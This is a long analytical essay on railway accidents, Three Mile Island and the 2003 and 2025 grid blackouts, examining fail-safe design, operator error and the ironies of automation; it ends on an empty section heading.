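Tyler thought nobody had improved the old arrangement because it had worked for eight or nine years. The five-minute rule had weakened in the same way. Legg had often shortened the interval, and the signalman in the station yard had stopped insisting on more than three minutes. The traffic manager, who was responsible for the rule, did not know this was happening. This is an early example of the normalization of deviance.

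Tiredness from a long shift is a poor explanation for the signalmen's mistakes, because Tyler noted that both men had only just come on duty. Many retellings still stress that Killick was working a 24-hour shift. The traffic manager had planned 18 hours on alternate Sundays, but the men had agreed to work 24 so that each could have a whole day with his family. Tyler thought 12 hours should be the limit.

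After a nine-day inquest, the coroner's jury found no negligence by either signalman and returned a verdict of manslaughter against Legg. The Spectator welcomed the verdict because it would force a thorough legal inquiry, but saw Legg as a scapegoat for "a system which postpones security to profit". The criminal court did not convict him. In an 1889 debate recorded in Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*, an MP complained that inquest juries had repeatedly accused railway workers of manslaughter, though trial juries had acquitted many of them.

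Legg was partly to blame, because he had broken a printed rule that would have given Killick more time. In Slater's computer simulation, Killick had little chance of flagging down a train when trains ran three minutes apart, but four minutes seemed to be enough. However, Legg had reason to think the telegraph would protect trains once they reached the tunnel, and Tyler accepted that Legg could not have expected this particular accident.

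When Killick waved the flag, he had no report that the Portsmouth train had left the tunnel. If it had broken down inside, letting Scott go on could have killed just as many people. Slater's suggestion that Killick and Scott caused the disaster by being too conscientious relies on hindsight, because it draws on Slater's later finding that the trains would have passed safely if Scott had driven straight through.

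The government chose not to legislate. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the President of the Board of Trade told the Commons in February 1862 that he had sent the railway companies an extract from Tyler's report. The President, Thomas Milner Gibson, added that there had been fewer accidents in 1861 than in any year since 1851 except two, although passenger numbers had doubled.

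### Abbots Ripton and the fail-safe principle

Tyler found that the company had not maintained its self-acting signals properly, but the design was also at fault. The treadle and catch had to move before the signal could go to danger. If they stuck, the signal stayed at clear and the next train could enter. A fail-safe signal would have gone to danger when the mechanism stuck.

Tyler applied the fail-safe principle in his own plan for a tunnel alarm. A former Clayton signalman had suggested a wire through the tunnel that anyone on a stranded train could pull to ring a bell at each end. Tyler worried that such rarely used equipment might be out of order when somebody needed it. He proposed instead running the ordinary telegraph wires within reach along the tunnel wall, with weak links that a guard could snap. The telegraph needles would then drop to the vertical, alerting both signalmen. Because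 the signalmen used those wires every day, they would also soon discover any fault.

The Great Northern Railway had signals that were partly fail-safe. The signalman pulled a wire to lower the arm to clear, and a counterweight raised it to danger if he let go or the wire broke. But on 21 January 1876, in a blizzard near Abbots Ripton, north of Huntingdon, snow and ice weighed down the arms and wires until the counterweights could not lift them. The signalmen moved their levers to danger, but the lamps still showed white, which then meant clear. The signalmen normally checked the signals by eye, but they couldn't see them through the snow.

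At Holme, a few miles north of Abbots Ripton, a signalman set his signals to stop a coal train so that the Scotch express could overtake it. The signal failed and the coal train ran past, but he concluded that its driver had disobeyed. The express followed at full speed, seeing white lights all the way, and hit the coal train as it backed into a siding at Abbots Ripton. The signalman there spent eight minutes trying to reach Huntingdon by telegraph, but the man at Huntingdon was busy and refused the message. An express for Leeds then ran into the wreckage, and thirteen people died in all.

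The signals were safe against a broken wire but not against extra weight, which shows that a device is fail-safe only against particular failures. The railway also left signals at clear unless there was a train to protect, so an arm that froze in place usually froze at clear. After the accident, railways made danger the normal position. The Great Northern adopted an arm that pivoted at its middle, which snow could not easily unbalance. Later, green replaced white as the light for clear, because a lamp with a broken red lens also shone white.

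### Whether safety devices make workers careless

Railway companies objected that new safety equipment was costly and unreliable, and that it would make their men careless. According to SREmG's *Clayton Tunnel Accident*, a history on a railway enthusiasts' site, the Brighton company said after the collision that better mechanical safeguards would make the men less alert, and stressed that a mechanical safeguard had just failed. The history cites no document for this, but Tyler later called the argument a favourite of those who opposed improvements.

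In 1861 Tyler partly agreed. He had never recommended self-acting signals for general use because he feared that men who found them almost always reliable might not be ready when they had to work them by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in 1983. Yet the company had introduced these signals because its men sometimes forgot to turn the ordinary ones to danger, so relying on vigilance had not worked well either.

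By the early 1870s Tyler had answered this more fully in his annual reports. He accepted that men might trust a safety device too much, but wrote that experience showed the risk was much greater without one. Men who had to take risks every day to keep the trains moving thought less and less about the danger, and managers found it harder to make them follow rules. Legg's shrinking intervals fit this pattern well, since he had no safety device to make him careless when he sent the trains out.

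The Abbots Ripton accident gives the companies' side more support. The express ran at full speed through a blizzard partly because railwaymen trusted the signals and the block system. The coroner's jury blamed the block system, but the official inquiry answered that no system could work with signals that gave false information. The two accidents show that the disputed effects were real, but they don't show which was larger.

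Accident rates are better evidence, though the available ones are rough. After a collision at Revere in 1871, Massachusetts railways widely adopted air brakes and stronger connections between carriages. Over the next seven years they carried about 230 million passengers, of whom only two died from causes beyond their own control. This period makes the new equipment look better than it was, because it begins just after one disaster and ends just before another, at Wollaston in 1878. Still, such a low figure suggests that safety devices did not make crews careless enough to cancel out the benefit.

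The design of the device also matters. British officials held that automatic equipment should support a competent signalman and stop him from doing something dangerous. Tyler's pinned needle would have done this. The interlocking of points and signals, which Tyler had praised and the Brighton company already used at its junctions, did it too. Killick's signal, by contrast, did part of his job for him and left him to notice the rare occasions when it failed.

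### Armagh and the Act of 1889

For most of this period Parliament relied on publicity. Acts of 1871, 1873 and 1878 made companies report their accidents and their progress with the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes, which work on every carriage of a train. Companies could still decide whether to adopt these measures.

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided the train to take the front part up first. The vacuum brake worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine, so the rear part had only hand brakes, and it rolled back down the hill into the next train. The official report, quoted in Hansard, gave 78 dead and 260 injured, and later counts put the dead at 80. The report concluded that an automatic brake would very probably have prevented the collision, and that the block system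 would have kept the following train at Armagh station and made the results much less serious.

The company had accepted a known risk. In Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, the President of the Board of Trade, Michael Hicks Beach, confirmed that an inspector had reported a failure of this type of brake in 1878 and that the company had kept using it.

That summer Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*. The Board of Trade could now order companies to use the block system on passenger lines, to interlock points and signals, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that came on automatically if they failed. Companies also had to report workers in safety posts who exceeded a set number of hours. Hicks Beach had also wanted powers over couplings and level crossings, but the final list left them out. Hansard records him regretting "very large and persistent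 opposition" to the bill.

### Automatic couplers and air brakes in the United States

Four years later, the United States passed the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers that locked on impact, so that nobody had to go between the cars, and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train from the engine. Until then, many American railwaymen joined freight cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into place and dropping in a pin. To slow a train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car.

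Coupling accidents killed or injured nearly 11,000 railway workers in 1892 and just over 2,000 in 1902, although the workforce had grown. The new couplers are the obvious explanation for such a large fall, though other changes may have contributed.

These couplers avoided the problem with Killick's signal because they removed the dangerous task of standing between the cars, where a moment of inattention could get a man crushed. If a coupler failed to lock, the cars usually did not join, and the crew could see that at once. Automatic air brakes were also fail-safe. Air pressure in a pipe along the train kept the brakes off, so if the train broke in two, the pressure fell and the brakes came on in both halves.

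## Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, shut itself down, and its emergency cooling started automatically. The operators then turned most of that cooling off because they concluded from their instruments that the reactor held too much water. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and part of the core melted. Most of the automatic equipment had worked, and the operators had more than two hours to notice the problem, whereas the signalman at Clayton Tunnel had only seconds to notice that an automatic signal had stuck.

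President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission published its report that October, and most later accounts take their times and figures from it.

### How the reactor was cooled

A pressurised water reactor heats water without letting it boil. Uranium atoms split in the core and give off heat, and pumps drive water past the fuel to carry the heat away. This primary water reaches about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and stays liquid only because it is kept at about 2,150 psi. It then flows through thousands of narrow tubes in the steam generators. Water from a separate supply surrounds the tubes and boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The steam then condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generators as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the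 steam generators can't keep removing heat from the primary water.

Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Unit 2 produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power. Decay produces roughly 6 per cent of that, or 166 megawatts, just after a shutdown, and still more than 30 megawatts an hour later. The core therefore has to stay under water long after the reactor is off, much as a steamboat's flues had to while the boat was stopped at a landing.

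A tank called the pressuriser keeps the primary water at the right pressure. It is partly full of water, with a cushion of steam on top that absorbs sudden changes in pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high, lets steam out, and should then shut. If it doesn't, the operators can close a second valve, the block valve, in the same pipe. No instrument at Unit 2 measured the depth of water over the core, so the operators judged how much water the whole system held from the level in the pressuriser.

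### The first eight minutes

Two maintenance workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purified the feedwater. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this equipment had been causing trouble for weeks and that the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with the problem. About half a minute after 4 a.m., the workers accidentally cut off the feedwater.

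The turbine stopped at once. Pressure rose in the primary system, and within three seconds the relief valve opened, as it should have. Five seconds later the control rods dropped into the core. The pressure fell, and 13 seconds into the accident the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

The valve's light on the control panel went out. The light responded only to the electrical signal that opened the valve, so a dark light meant that the valve had received the command to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The signalmen at Abbots Ripton also could not tell from their controls whether a command had been carried out, but in good weather they could check a signal by looking at it. The operators could not see the relief valve because it was inside a sealed concrete building.

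Emergency feedwater pumps had also started automatically, but their water could not reach the steam generators because workers had left a valve closed in each line after a test two days earlier. Elish writes that the control room had no indicator for these valves, but the Kemeny Commission found that it had two warning lights. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody could explain why the operators missed the other. An operator discovered the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The Commission thought this delay made little difference to the damage, although it distracted the crew at a bad moment.

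Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary system. This was the correct response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, an operator named Edward Frederick made the decisive mistake of shutting off one pump and cutting the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, more than three times what the remaining pump supplied at the reduced rate.

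### Why the operators cut the cooling

Frederick cut the flow because the level in the pressuriser was rising fast. In most leaks the level and the pressure fall together, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water from the rest of the system surged up towards it. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed more water into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed that the pressuriser was filling up, but the level no longer indicated how much water covered the core.

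Frederick told the Commission that he had expected the system to go "solid", meaning that water would fill the pressuriser and leave no steam cushion. Because water hardly compresses, a small disturbance can then raise the pressure enough to damage pipes and valves. Instructors had taught the operators to avoid going solid, both at the plant and in the Navy, where all four men on the shift had first worked with reactors.

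The operators had not been taught when to ignore that rule. Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, trained them on a simulator that could not show the level rising while the pressure fell. The Commission also found the relevant written procedures so confusing that an operator could read them as recommending what the crew did. Falling pressure should still have made the crew suspect a leak, but they acted on the level reading, which they had been told to fear.

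The operators had other evidence that the relief valve was open. The pipe beyond it reached 285 degrees, and one emergency procedure gave 200 degrees as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew had grown used to readings near 200. This was normalization of deviance, like the shortened intervals between trains at Brighton. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping steam were behind the main panel, where the operators couldn't see them.

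More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A printer recorded the alarms in order, but at one point it was running over two and a half hours behind.

Soon after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. To save them from damage, the crew shut down two at 5.14 and the other two at 5.41. This would have been reasonable if the reactor had been full of water, but it wasn't. Shutting down the pumps stopped the flow that had been carrying away some of the heat, and the top of the core was soon dry.

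At 6.22 the crew closed the block valve, after a newly arrived supervisor reviewed the readings. The relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Almost another hour passed before the operators restored a strong flow of injection water, and the Commission could not explain the delay. They did not get a main pump running and restore steady cooling until that evening, nearly 16 hours after the accident began.

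### Damage and health effects

At the worst point in the accident, about two thirds of the core was above the water. The fuel was in tubes of zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures and releases hydrogen. Early that afternoon, the hydrogen burned inside the reactor building, but the building held. Elish writes that over a third of the core melted, and estimates made after workers had opened the reactor are closer to half. The Commission expected the accident to cost between one and two billion dollars, and Unit 2 never ran again.

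Some radioactive gas escaped, most of it xenon, which the body does not retain. Government scientists estimated the combined dose to everyone within 50 miles at about 3,300 person-rem (one person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person). The average for the roughly 2.2 million people in that area was 0.0015 rem, compared with about 0.1 rem a year from natural sources. A common assumption in radiation protection is that each person-rem causes about 0.0005 fatal cancers, no matter how many people share the dose. On that basis the accident would cause one or two deaths (3,300 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.7), an increase too small for any study to detect because several hundred thousand people in the same population would die of cancer anyway.

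The calculation depends on the dose estimate, which the epidemiologist Steve Wing disputed. In 1997 he and his colleagues reported that cancer, particularly lung cancer, had risen more in the areas where the gas was thought to have drifted, and argued that the doses must have been higher than the official figures. Evelyn Talbott's team at the University of Pittsburgh followed more than 32,000 nearby residents for about 20 years and found no consistent link between the release and deaths. The low estimate is more likely to be right, because doses large enough to produce a visible rise in cancer within a few years should have left other traces. The best-established health effect was distress. Officials contradicted one another for days, and on 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

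### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same sequence had already happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection pumps. The core was unharmed because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, compared with 97 per cent at Three Mile Island. Since crews at two plants made the same mistake, it is hard to blame it on the failings of particular operators.

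Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, investigated the event and asked colleagues in November 1977 whether customers needed better guidance on using the pumps. One replied that the operators had acted correctly, given how the company had trained them. This was true, but it should have led him to question the training.

Kelly then went to Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo to the licensing manager dated 9 February 1978, Dunn called the problem a "serious concern". He wrote that once the pumps started automatically, they must stay at full flow until they could make up for all the heat from the reactor. He added that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, fuel damage would have been quite possible and perhaps probable.

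The company did not pass this advice on. In August 1978, a manager in the department that dealt with customers asked whether following it might make the system go solid. This was a fair question, since the training stressed that danger, but nobody settled it before the accident seven months later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, did not warn the plants either, although one of its officials had pointed out in January 1978 that a misleading level could make operators cut the injection.

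After the accident, the NRC cited the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) invoked a rule that companies must have procedures for evaluating deviations or informing the customer about them. The rule fits the case well, because some people at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger but the company had no reliable way to turn what they saw into an instruction. Citing the manufacturer also spared the NRC from examining why it had said nothing itself.

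The accident surprised the operators, but it should not have surprised the company or the regulator. Dunn's memo is unusually strong evidence of this because he wrote it 13 months beforehand, so hindsight cannot have coloured it. Both organisations let a warning pass between departments without resolving it. That is closer to negligence than to what the steamboat owners did, since neither organisation seems to have weighed the risk and decided to accept it. A single page of advice might have prevented the damage, which matters for Perrow's theory of normal accidents because he drew it largely from Three Mile Island.

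The Commission took a similar view. It named the operators' actions as the main factor that turned a small fault into a serious accident, but traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier events. Elish shows that newspapers mostly reported the part about the operators' actions.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason why operators might fail in such emergencies. She wrote that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but automate only what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest. Operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This is the hardest part of the job, and they no longer do the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

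Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who once adjusted a process smoothly may overshoot when he takes over, and he cannot tell whether the odd readings that follow come from the fault or from his own clumsiness. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also starts without a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one.

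Watching is no easier, since vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. If the computer was given control because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used her list to assess computer systems three decades later.

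Parts of her argument fit Three Mile Island closely. She warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and said that automatic systems should fail obviously, which the relief valve did not. She also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. The crew had a rule about the pressuriser, but they needed to understand why the water level in it was rising.

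The accident gives much less support to Bainbridge's central claim, that automation wears away skill. Unit 2 had been in commercial operation for only three months, and there is little sign that the crew had forgotten something they once knew. Nobody had taught them that the water level could rise during a leak. More hours on the company's simulator would have made things worse by strengthening the habit that led Frederick to cut the flow. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce unknown faults, but this fault was known after Davis-Besse, and the manufacturer could have programmed it into the simulator.

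The two hours also fit poorly with her account of the operator who lacks time to form a picture of the plant. This crew formed one within minutes, but it was wrong, and they then interpreted the hot pipe and the shaking pumps to fit it. It took someone who had not been there for those first minutes to look at the valve again.

The journalist Mike Gray, whom Elish quotes, concluded more bluntly that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. He was probably right about the core. Bainbridge held that failures which develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She thought nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Three Mile Island had the automatic response, but the operators could cancel it less than three minutes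 after it began. Dunn's remedy was to let them do so only under stated conditions. The plant would still have needed operators, because the automatic system could not find the leak or open the feedwater valves that workers had left shut.

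## Power grid blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software used by the operators of an electricity grid in Ohio stalled, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had more than a hundred alarms but trusted the wrong gauge. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal affected about 60 million people, according to Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Power stations disconnected themselves one after another to protect their equipment, and the grid collapsed in about half a minute.

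### Balance and protection

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power stations have to produce it at the moment customers use it. If they produce too little, every generator on the network slows slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second in North America or 50 in Europe. If they produce too much, the frequency rises. Large deviations can damage turbines. As a last resort, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest, a step engineers call load shedding.

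Operators also have little control over the route power takes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that current divides among all available lines, so when one line goes out of service, its load immediately shifts to the others. North American operators therefore follow a rule called N-1, under which the grid must always be able to lose any single line or generator without overloading anything else. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to restore that ability.

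Protective relays guard power lines against damage. The most common type divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops and the relay disconnects the line. But an overloaded line in a weakened grid also has low voltage and high current, so the relay may disconnect it even when there is no short circuit. The neighbouring lines then have to carry more current, and their relays may disconnect them too. Automatic selling in a falling market can spread in a similar way.

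### The alarm failure in Ohio

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. The day was hot but ordinary, with peak demand of 12,165 megawatts (MW), below the record of 13,299 MW. At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which left the area more dependent on power from elsewhere.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running the program failed at 14:41. The system moved the server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. The pens on some of the control room's paper charts kept drawing flat lines.

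The failing servers automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, although the alarms were still not working. The staff had not told the operators about the problem, and they did not ask them whether the alarms had come back.

FirstEnergy's system could report a failed power line but not its own failure. Killick's bell at Clayton Tunnel probably had the same defect, since a stuck signal produced only silence. A fail-safe design would have sent a regular signal and sounded a separate alarm if that signal stopped. FirstEnergy had reason to want such a check, because its alarms had failed before and it had already decided to replace the software. One employee told investigators that he was not surprised when the alarms failed again. The company said that this kind of failure was new, but it knew the program was unreliable and had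 no check on it, which looks more like negligence than surprise.

### Three lines and many phone calls

At 15:05:41 a tree caused a short circuit on the 345,000-volt Harding-Chamberlin line, and the line disconnected. The Hanna-Juniper line followed at 15:32:03 and the Star-South Canton line at 15:41:35. All three lines touched trees that had grown into space FirstEnergy should have kept clear, and a crew trimming trees nearby saw the contact on Hanna-Juniper. Lines sag as they heat up, but the Task Force found that all three were within their emergency ratings, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load.

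Just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, as the N-1 rule requires. After the first line failed, the grid no longer met that rule. The rule allowed 30 minutes for recovery, until 15:35, but the second line failed after 26. Even operators who knew about the first failure could have followed the rule and still acted too late to prevent the second.

FirstEnergy's operators did not know that anything was wrong, although other people kept telling them. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a brief interruption on a line the two companies shared. When it called again at 15:19, the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant called three times to report voltage swings. The operators rarely shared these clues with one another. One of them worked across the hall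 from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no wall map that might have shown which lines were out. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a backup check. But at midday its analyst switched off the automatic runs of its computer model of the grid to correct an error, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. A missing update about another line caused more trouble, and the model was not working normally again until 16:04. The backup therefore failed on the same afternoon as the system it was backing up, for an unrelated reason.

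### The cascade

After three large lines failed, power shifted to the smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, which began to fail too. One of them, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later, a relay disconnected the large Sammis-Star line.

The relay on the Sammis-Star line responded as if there were a short circuit, although nothing had touched the line. The line's voltage had dropped to about 91 per cent of normal, and its current had risen to about 120 per cent of its rating. The relay measured the ratio of voltage to current, which was low enough to trigger that response, at about three quarters of its value at full voltage and rated current (0.91 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.76).

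After that, nobody could have stopped the cascade. Lines disconnected across Ohio and Michigan, and the power they had carried surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The surge tripped more relays, which cut the Northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid. The Northeast now had too little generation to meet its demand, and protective equipment began shutting down its generators. By 16:13, seven minutes after the loss of Sammis-Star, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were off. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

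Most of the relays operated as they were set to, but the settings were not necessarily right. Many lines disconnected on a backup setting that is meant to catch short circuits well beyond the line's far end and should not operate in a typical emergency. The Task Force also found that nobody had coordinated the settings for lines, generators and load shedding to limit a cascade. Each owner had protected its own equipment, but nobody was responsible for protecting the network as a whole.

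The cascade stopped where the disturbance had weakened with distance or met stronger parts of the network. Québec was almost entirely unaffected because direct-current links join it to its neighbours, and disturbances pass through these less easily. The links are a good example of deliberately loose coupling, but they cannot provide instant support when a neighbour loses a generator.

### Whether anyone could have stopped it

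FirstEnergy had an hour between the first line failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time would have prevented the wider blackout. That is 2.4 per cent of the demand eventually lost.

That amount is also more than a fifth of what the Cleveland-Akron area was using that day. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that would have acted in time, and few of the switches that cut off customers could be operated from the control room. Its shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system. The remaining 20 minutes were probably not enough to cut off that many customers, even if somebody had given the order at once. There was an hour in which to act, but only a company that had prepared could have used most of it.

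The Task Force mainly blamed organisations, above all FirstEnergy, for failures of planning, monitoring, training and tree trimming. The official account, at least, did not blame the operators on shift the way operators at Three Mile Island had been blamed. The Task Force also listed seven violations of the industry's reliability rules, but NERC, the industry body that wrote them, had no power to enforce them. A study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was about average for the industry, which suggests that the industry's standard was too low. The Task Force's most important recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, and Congress did so in 2005.

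### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The grid in Spain failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little load produce reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, traces the trouble back to the morning. Voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Later, power began to swing back and forth across the network. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with agreed measures, but these also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

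Three things made it hard to bring the voltage down. First, operators switched shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) on and off by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected. Second, many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant absorbing 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. Third, some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

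In the minute before the collapse, small wind and solar plants producing 208 MW disconnected for reasons that investigators had not established, according to Enlit World. Then came three larger losses:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

These losses totaled 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and losing its output reduced the load on some lines. Both effects raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in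 Portugal, which was all of their demand. Portugal had its power back after 12 hours and Spain after 16.

Load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers, might have prevented the 2003 blackout in Ohio, but it could not stop the 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal. It started automatically in both countries, but it is designed for a shortage of generation and does not correct high voltage. It can even raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power.

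The harm came partly from automatic actions that were each correct, since a generator that stays connected at too high a voltage can be destroyed. But ENTSO-E found that many protection settings departed from the legal requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. It is doubtful whether the first large disconnection, at Granada, was correct. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that protection on the lower-voltage side of a transformer disconnected it when the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts. That was below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts for that grid, and even below Portugal's stricter limit of 420.

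### The dispute over blame in Spain

ENTSO-E's panel had 49 members, including an expert from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. The panel's investigation, like one into an air accident, was not meant to assign liability. Its main conclusion, that many factors interacted, gives no party reason to object. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

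In June 2025 the Spanish government's inquiry blamed Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, for scheduling too few power stations that could control voltage. It also blamed generating companies for not controlling voltage as the rules required. Red Eléctrica blamed the generating companies, which replied that keeping the voltage within limits was the grid operator's job.

The panel's findings partly support both sides. Some generators did break the rules, but the rules did not specify how fast a power station had to respond to a change in voltage, and generators faced no financial penalty for failing to absorb enough reactive power. Red Eléctrica relied on manual switching, which could be too slow to control the problem. The maximum permitted voltage was also close to the level at which plants disconnected. The CNMC, the regulator now judging the companies, had accepted the narrow margin within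 which they worked.

Critics of the government have blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants for the blackout. Cortinas said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is fair about the technology, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if they have suitable equipment and the rules require it. But many Spanish plants did not control voltage, so the way Spain had added renewables was part of the cause.

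The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, sees Red Eléctrica as responsible but has also opened cases against Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Three cases involve alleged very serious breaches, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. By early December 2026, the regulator had calculated the first proposed fines, which are for minor breaches and cannot exceed 600,000 euros each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last. The oil company Repsol is also suing Red Eléctrica and the three utilities' distribution companies for €120 million over damage at five industrial sites, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m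 over 2025 blackout* (2026).

The regulator also called the recovery of power "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. Some power stations in the emergency plans turned out to be unavailable, so operators had to use others.

### Time to act in the two blackouts

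In Ohio the people in charge had time to act but did not know they needed to. A working alarm, or one phone call taken seriously, could have changed what they did. In Spain a better alarm would have made little difference after 12:32:57, because nobody can diagnose a fault and switch equipment by hand in 20 seconds. Only automatic voltage control, or protection settings that kept the plants connected for longer, could have helped by then, and engineers would have had to set these up beforehand.

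The contrast is less sharp over the whole day, because people had time to act on both grids before events became too fast for them. Spain's operators had been dealing with unstable voltage for two hours before the last 20 seconds, and Ohio's last seven minutes were as far beyond human control as those 20 seconds were.

Neither blackout was a complete surprise. Spain's came closer to being one, because Europe had never had a blackout caused by high voltage. But the narrow voltage margin and the fixed behaviour of the wind and solar plants came from rules that anyone in the industry could have read.

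### How often large blackouts happen

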